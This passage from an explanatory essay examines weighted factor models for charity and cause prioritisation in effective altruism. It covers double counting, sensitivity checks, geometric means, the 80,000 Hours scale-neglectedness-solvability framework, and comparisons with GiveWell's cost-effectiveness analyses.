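Counting one consideration under more than one criterion can also change the exchange rate without anyone noticing. Suppose idea X scores 8 on cost-effectiveness and 5 on evidence, while Y scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, Y wins by 7.0 to 6.5. If a colleague adds the size of the problem as a third equally weighted criterion, on which X scores 8 and Y scores 5, X wins by 7.0 to 6.3. But if the cost-effectiveness estimate already took the size of the problem into account, the new criterion adds no information and only cuts the weight on evidence from a half to a third.

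Charity Entrepreneurship's question lists for 2019/2020 contain several overlaps of this kind. The strength of the idea includes rough cost-effectiveness, and limiting factors include the size of the problem. Execution difficulty includes questions about costs and about whether a subtly wrong decision would ruin the charity's cost-effectiveness. The risk that founders lose their focus on doing good appears under both execution difficulty and externalities. The record of similar projects appears once under evidence and twice under execution difficulty.

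The rankings may still have been right. Researchers gave each main criterion an overall score rather than adding up the answers, so a careful researcher could have allowed for the repetition. But the structure made double counting easy, and CE's first sort added to the problem by averaging the WFM with a separate CEA.

Two columns can be correlated without double counting. In 1974, the police in Denver wanted a new bullet with more power to stop an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. As Dawes recounts, two researchers asked ballistics experts to rate bullets on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The two risks were almost perfectly correlated, because both depended on how far a bullet penetrated. But injuries to suspects and injuries to bystanders are separate harms, so it was reasonable to count both. The policymakers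 couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it.

The UK government advises analysts to keep correlated criteria unless performance on one clearly affects performance on the other. But a causal link doesn't always mean double counting. A malaria programme may improve school attendance by keeping children healthy, and someone who values education for its own sake can count both benefits. A better test for a problem-size column is to imagine two equally cost-effective ideas and ask whether the one that tackles a bigger problem is still preferable. If it is, perhaps because the charity would have more room to grow, the column should measure room to grow instead. Otherwise, analysts should remove the column.

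When two criteria overlap, the simplest remedy is to merge them. If both have to stay, they can split the weight of a single criterion. Giving cost-effectiveness and problem size 25% each and evidence 50% puts Y ahead again, 7.0 to 6.5. Here, splitting the weight has exactly the same effect as merging because the two overlapping columns have identical scores. When criteria overlap only partly, it is an approximate correction.

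### Testing the ranking

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the weights or scores to see whether the ranking changes. In an example from UK government guidance, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when one criterion has 50% of the weight. Raising that weight to 60%, and lowering two of the others by five percentage points each, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guidance suggests stakeholders may need to discuss the trade-off further, and both options might go on the shortlist.

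If the weights on evidence and ease stay in a ratio of three to two, idea B ranks first among the three charity ideas when cost-effectiveness has between about 41% and 58% of the weight. C ranks first below that range, and A ranks first above it. A researcher who is sure that the right weight is close to 50% can choose B with some confidence. One who would accept anything from 35% to 65% can't choose among the three from the table alone, and she would do better to spend her time improving the scores or reading more about all three ideas.

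The survey team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, believes that people in effective altruism often skip such checks. Its short post about building WFMs, *Some things you might want to do*, lists neglected topics, including when to normalise, how to find out which factors drive a result, and how to measure disagreement between scorers. The post gives no figures on how common the neglect is, but Ambitious Impact's checklist for reviewing country rankings is one example. It covers whether the weights are reasonable and whether the author has explained them, but not whether the top countries would stay the same if the weights changed.

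Small changes to the weights can miss double counting and rank reversal. If one criterion duplicates another, the ranking may look stable because both columns favour the same option. Removing one column at a time is more likely to expose the duplication. If the table uses z-scores, removing one option at a time is more likely to expose rank reversal. Together, these checks take a few minutes in a spreadsheet.

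## Adding, multiplying and cost-effectiveness analysis

If criteria only matter in combination, adding their scores doesn't work, however well the weights are chosen. In 2024 Soemano Zeijlmans, who had worked with WFMs at Ambitious Impact, illustrated this on the EA Forum with the example of a charity that treats an imaginary disease and is choosing between four imaginary countries.

| Country | Presence of the disease (30%) | Lack of diagnostic tools (25%) | Ease of starting a charity (20%) | Few similar charities (25%) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
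|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abiertia | 7 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 6.10 | 5.59 |
| Astheniland | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6.70 | 6.53 |
| Vitaris Islands | 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6.80 | 4.74 |
| Saludistan | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.00 | 0.00 |

The usual weighted sum (the arithmetic mean column) ranks Saludistan first, although nobody there has the disease. Its full marks on the other three criteria outweigh its zero for prevalence, even though they are no use to a charity with no patients. Astheniland, where the disease is most common, ranks third.

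### The geometric mean

Zeijlmans's remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With weights that sum to one, the formula is:

geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

For Saludistan, the formula includes 0^0.3, which is zero, so the whole product is zero. Astheniland comes first because it has no very low score. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum:

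log(geometric mean) = (w₁ × log s₁) + (w₂ × log s₂) + … + (wₙ × log sₙ)

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the geometric mean ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores. The exchange rate between factors is still fixed, but it applies to proportional changes instead of points, so raising a score from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10. As a score approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so high scores on other factors can't make up for it.

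Zeijlmans says that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, already uses geometric means. CEARCH, an organisation that looks for promising causes, uses them to rank countries.

Multiplying scores suits choices where an option has to meet every criterion, unlike choosing a novel, where an exciting book can be worth reading even if it isn't funny. It also can't handle negative values, such as a career that does harm, or z-scores, which are negative for every option below the average.

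A score of 0 also has to mean "none". Some people rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The geometric mean would then eliminate the country with the fewest patients, even if it had a million. If the scale started at 1 instead, Saludistan would get 5.01 and overtake the Vitaris Islands, which do have patients. The formula would also eliminate an idea that scored 0 for evidence only because nobody had studied it.

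A staff member at CEARCH replied to Zeijlmans that multiplying makes the result more sensitive to errors in single scores, so adding may be better when the data are poor. This is true for low scores, but multiplying is less sensitive to errors in high ones. If Abiertia's score of 3 for few similar charities should have been 1, correcting it lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.50 and the geometric mean by 1.34. Reducing its score for ease from 10 to 8 lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.40 but the geometric mean by only 0.24. Multiplying is therefore risky in a quick first sort, where one careless low score can eliminate a good idea.

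The choice of formula may also matter less than the choice of scores. Zeijlmans took another example from an Animal Advocacy Africa report on which animals to help and adapted it to the Netherlands. The country has hardly any working animals, but they rank second on the arithmetic mean, with a total of 7.10. On the geometric mean their total falls to 5.50, but they still rank second, ahead of companion animals. The report's author agreed with the criticism but said that it hadn't affected the research outcomes in that case.

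Working animals stay second largely because they scored 1 for scale while companion animals scored only 2. The real difference in size is enormous, but no formula can recover it from these scores, and the geometric mean treats companion animals as a group only twice the size of working animals.

### Multiplying real quantities

Michael St Jules, who writes about prioritisation on the EA Forum, suggested a more thorough fix in reply to Zeijlmans. He proposed that researchers keep factors such as the number of people affected and the probability of success in their own units where they can. They would then multiply the factors, usually without weights, and add only separate effects.

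Weights in a geometric mean act as exponents, so they distort the result when the factors really do multiply. If one country has twice as many patients as another and is otherwise identical, a charity might do twice as much good in the first country. Doubling the chance of success would also double the good done. But with weights of 30% and 20%, doubling the first factor multiplies the geometric mean by 1.23 and doubling the second multiplies it by 1.15, a difference that comes only from the weights.

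80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, built a framework of this kind for comparing global problems. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, created the first version. As 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains, the informal version can lead to double counting. The quantitative version defines three factors so that their units cancel:

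- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiplying all three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, but only because each factor has a strict definition. An earlier version scored solvability qualitatively, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* redefined it as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve.

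Because the factors vary so widely, 80,000 Hours scored them on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every tenfold difference, and added the scores. Here are two invented problems scored with its tables. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is equivalent to one year in full health.

| | Problem X | Problem Y |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained each year by solving it | 100 million (12 points) | 10 million (10 points) |
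| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% (4 points) | 10% (6 points) |
| Current annual spending | $100 million (6 points) | $10 million (8 points) |
| Total score | 22 | 24 |
| Cost per QALY | $100 | $10 |

Doubling spending on X costs $100 million and gains 1% of 100 million QALYs, or one million. The same gain costs $10 million for Y, so Y's two-point lead means that it is ten times as cost-effective. Each total in the table is the logarithm of a cost-effectiveness estimate, even though the table looks like a WFM with equal weights. Doubling the weight on scale would be a mistake, because a problem ten times as large would then count as a hundred times as pressing.

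The framework therefore doesn't allow arbitrary weights on the three factors, but scoring scale still requires exchange rates between different kinds of benefit. 80,000 Hours gave the same score to saving 10 million QALYs a year, raising global economic output by $1 trillion a year and cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.01%. It called such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and someone who cares less about future generations would set them very differently.

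Solvability probably affects the ranking less than its eight-point scale suggests. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem, say 10%. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get 10% solved. A problem ten times easier would be almost solved after one doubling. Few problems worth considering fall outside those limits, so most solvability scores should lie within four points of one another. The assumption fails for problems that nobody knows how to approach and for those that need a large minimum outlay. As a commenter pointed out, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing towards vaccinating the world against COVID-19.

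### Correlated guesses, and the end of the scores

*Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* (St Jules, 2020) showed that multiplying best guesses can mislead when the guesses depend on each other. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be huge and hard (scale 100, with 1% solved by doubling the resources spent on it) or small and easy (scale 1, with 100% solved). Doubling the resources does 1 unit of good in either case. But the average scale is 50.5 and the average solvability is 50.5%, which multiply to 25.5. This overstates the value of the work about 25 times, or by almost three points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

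When the factors rise and fall together, the error is in the opposite direction, has no upper limit in general, and tends to grow with uncertainty. St Jules gives the example of wild animal suffering. If more species turn out to be sentient, the problem is larger, and it may also be harder to solve.

A related mistake is to average the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. With a 90% chance that a factor is one million and a 10% chance that it is one billion, averaging the logarithms gives 12.6 points. The expected value is about 101 million, which gives 16.0 points. Averaging the logarithms undervalues long shots, so researchers should calculate expected values before they take logarithms. St Jules thinks organisations mostly avoid this mistake and is more worried about individuals working alone.

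Errors of three points were large enough to matter. 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems were at least four points apart (a factor of 100), and treated a gap of three points or less as a close call. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the 2016 scores implied that risks from artificial intelligence were over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours didn't believe that the largest gaps in its scores were real, partly because a very high score may just reflect a mistake.

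It later stopped ranking problems by numerical scores. Arden, its website director, explained on the EA Forum that the estimates had not really driven its views and had looked more precise than they were. Vasco Grilo, who often writes there about cost-effectiveness, asked whether it had considered a WFM built from the factors that did drive its views. Arden was unsure this would be worth the time and expected it to look too precise as well.

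80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* still refers to scale, neglectedness and solvability, but staff now rank problems by judgement, drawing on research and outside advice. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) describes a move to a more unified ranking. 80,000 Hours dropped "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism, partly because they were hard to compare with the problems they help to solve. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on the effects of advanced AI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems, so its ranking of those problems rests mainly on old research.

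### Whether one factor should be able to decide

If multiplying real quantities is better in principle, the case for a WFM depends on how people make mistakes. Charity Entrepreneurship argues that one very large number can outweigh everything else in a CEA, whereas a WFM limits the influence of each criterion, which it calls "sandboxing". St Jules replies that one factor may dominate for good reason, and that a WFM may prevent this only because its scores don't grow in line with impact.

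Suppose two programmes cost the same and help each person equally. P would reach 10,000 people and has an 80% chance of working, while Q would reach 10 million and has a 1% chance. On average, P helps 8,000 people and Q helps 100,000, so a cost-effectiveness analysis favours Q by 12.5 to 1. In a weighted factor model, P might score 4 for reach (on a logarithmic scale) and 8 for its chance of success, while Q scores 7 and 0.1. With equal weights, the model favours P, with an average score of 6.0 to Q's 3.55.

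The WFM gives the wrong answer if Q's chance of success really is 1%. But if somebody made that number up and the real chance is 0.01%, Q helps only 1,000 people and the WFM is right. Q is better as long as its chance of success is above 0.08%, so a researcher should find out whether it is. That question is obvious from the CEA but can be easy to miss in the WFM. A WFM also limits well-established numbers as much as doubtful ones, so it would limit Q's score even if good trials supported the 1%.

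Still, errors in CEAs can be very large. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* reports that GiveWell found five errors in a published figure for deworming, which helped to overstate its cost-effectiveness about a hundredfold. The programme with the best estimate is also likely to have errors in its favour, a problem called the *optimizer's curse*. The top option in a WFM has the same problem, but the limits on each score keep the error smaller. For these reasons, CE planned to give CEAs between 20% and 33% of the weight in its 2019/2020 decisions, although it thought they had the clearest theoretical link to the good a charity does.

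In the comments on *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model*, Grilo said he would prefer a CEA to a WFM that covered the same variables and options. Savoie replied that he would find a WFM more useful every time if each took less than five hours, but that the answer was much less clear at 50 hours. Grilo agreed that CEAs become relatively more valuable as researchers spend longer on them.

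Neither of them cited a test, and five hours is only Savoie's rule of thumb. Multiplying three or four rough numbers can also take less time than building a full WFM. Savoie's view is most plausible when a researcher would have to invent most of the inputs to a CEA. If reliable figures for reach, effect and cost already exist, converting them into scores only discards information.

Health economists face a similar choice. Bates, in *Change Our Mind Contest entry*, calls health economics and effective altruism "sister disciplines" because both try to do the most good with a fixed budget. A health service that pays for a new drug has to give up other treatments, so it needs to know whether the drug does more good than they do. Cost per QALY allows that comparison, but a WFM total allows it only if somebody has scored those treatments in the same table.

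### What GiveWell does

GiveWell is the best-known user of CEAs in effective altruism. GiveWell (2026) calls them the single most important input into its grant recommendations, but also says the numbers are extremely rough. As of May 2026, it funds programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which is based on giving cash to people in poverty. When two organisations have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as their track records.

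GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, has said that cost-effectiveness estimates make up "80% plus" of the case for its malaria and deworming programmes. Arjmand, writing for GiveWell, thought this figure was reasonable but said that GiveWell has no official figure and that the share varies by grant. GiveWell's *How we work* says it may fund a grant slightly below the threshold if the grant looks especially strong in other ways, and may reject one slightly above it.

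From 2014 to 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators estimated the number of animals spared per dollar, then switched to a qualitative approach because of the limits of cost-effectiveness models, according to its *Recommendation Criteria for Animal Advocacy Charities*. By 2022 it was scoring programmes on scale, tractability and neglectedness.

GiveWell has also put small scoring models inside its CEAs. An older version of its spreadsheet listed more than 60 effects that the main models left out, with a rough guess at the size of each. Staff scored each guess on how well they could justify it, how easily they could model the effect, and whether other GiveWell models included that effect. The three scores gave a total between 1 and 9, and GiveWell counted 10% of the guess for each point.

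For example, some children would take deworming tablets even without the charity's programme. GiveWell guessed that this cut the programme's value by 35%. The guess scored 1, 1 and 2, so GiveWell counted 40% of it and reduced the value by 14%.

Joshi, of the charity evaluator SoGive, objected that this method shrinks every uncertain effect towards zero. This is cautious when the effect is a benefit, but it makes a charity look better when the effect is a harm, and more so the more uncertain the harm is. Joshi modelled the deworming effect in more detail and got a reduction of 11.7%, close to GiveWell's 14%, but attributed the agreement to chance. Counting GiveWell's rough guesses in full would have lowered the estimate for New Incentives, which pays parents in Nigeria to vaccinate their children, by about 8%.

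The objection is sound, and the second criterion makes the problem worse. If the deworming effect had been easy to model, it would have scored 3 instead of 1 and the reduction would have been 21%, even though ease of modeling doesn't affect how many children take tablets at home.

In *A method for estimating adult consumption effects of interventions*, Guyenet built a full WFM for GiveWell to estimate one missing input. GiveWell had direct evidence on whether drugs that prevent seasonal malaria in childhood raise living standards later in life, but none for vitamin A supplements. Guyenet scored both programmes from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, including direct evidence (35% of the weight), cognitive ability (15%) and weight gain (15%). The total for vitamin A was 47% of the total for the malaria drugs, so he estimated that its long-term benefit was 47% as large.

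That step treats the ratio of two WFM totals as a ratio of real effects, but the scores aren't proportional to effects. Two programmes with equally compelling evidence would both score 4 even if one raised adult consumption by 1.1% and the other by 11%. The 47% is therefore best understood as a structured guess. Guyenet also doubted whether direct evidence should be a criterion, since it penalises programmes that researchers have studied less.

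GiveWell's main models have also had problems. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* concluded that they had become too complex. The one for malaria nets ran to 225 lines, and GiveWell believes this complexity led to at least two errors. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reported that GiveWell had made versions of 15 to 25 lines for all its top charities, but had made little progress on simplifying the underlying models. This supports Savoie's point that CEAs are prone to error, though GiveWell tried to simplify its CEAs rather than replace them with WFMs.

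### Sequence and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the dispute in more general terms in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). *Sequence thinking* means combining a best guess on every question in a single model and accepting whatever conclusion follows. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several perspectives, working out which choice each one supports, and giving less weight to the less reliable perspectives.

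Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn to allow for various doubts, leaving 1/8,000 of it. If the original number was large enough, the space charity would still rank higher. A cluster thinker would count that result as one weak point in the space charity's favour, but would favour the vaccination charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organisation, more expert support and a better record for charities of its type.

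He thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, mainly because one missing or misjudged factor can badly distort a long calculation. He cites an argument for having one's body frozen after death that depends on ten propositions, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of just one is 1 in 100,000, the conclusion no longer holds. He adds that successful forecasters tend to combine several models without relying too much on any one. But he prefers sequence thinking for generating ideas and for discussion, because it makes assumptions explicit and can lead to surprising conclusions.

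A WFM resembles cluster thinking because it limits the influence of each factor. But cluster thinking combines the conclusions of whole models and limits the influence of each conclusion according to its reliability. A WFM combines features of an option and usually gives a given feature the same weight for every option. CE's practice of averaging a WFM with a CEA, expert views and informed consideration was therefore closer to cluster thinking than the WFM alone.

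The two styles also disagree less as evidence improves. Karnofsky says a reliable enough estimate of expected value will settle the decision under either style. When an estimate is doubtful, he advises reducing the uncertainty, because showing that the argument has no obvious flaw is not enough to give it more weight.
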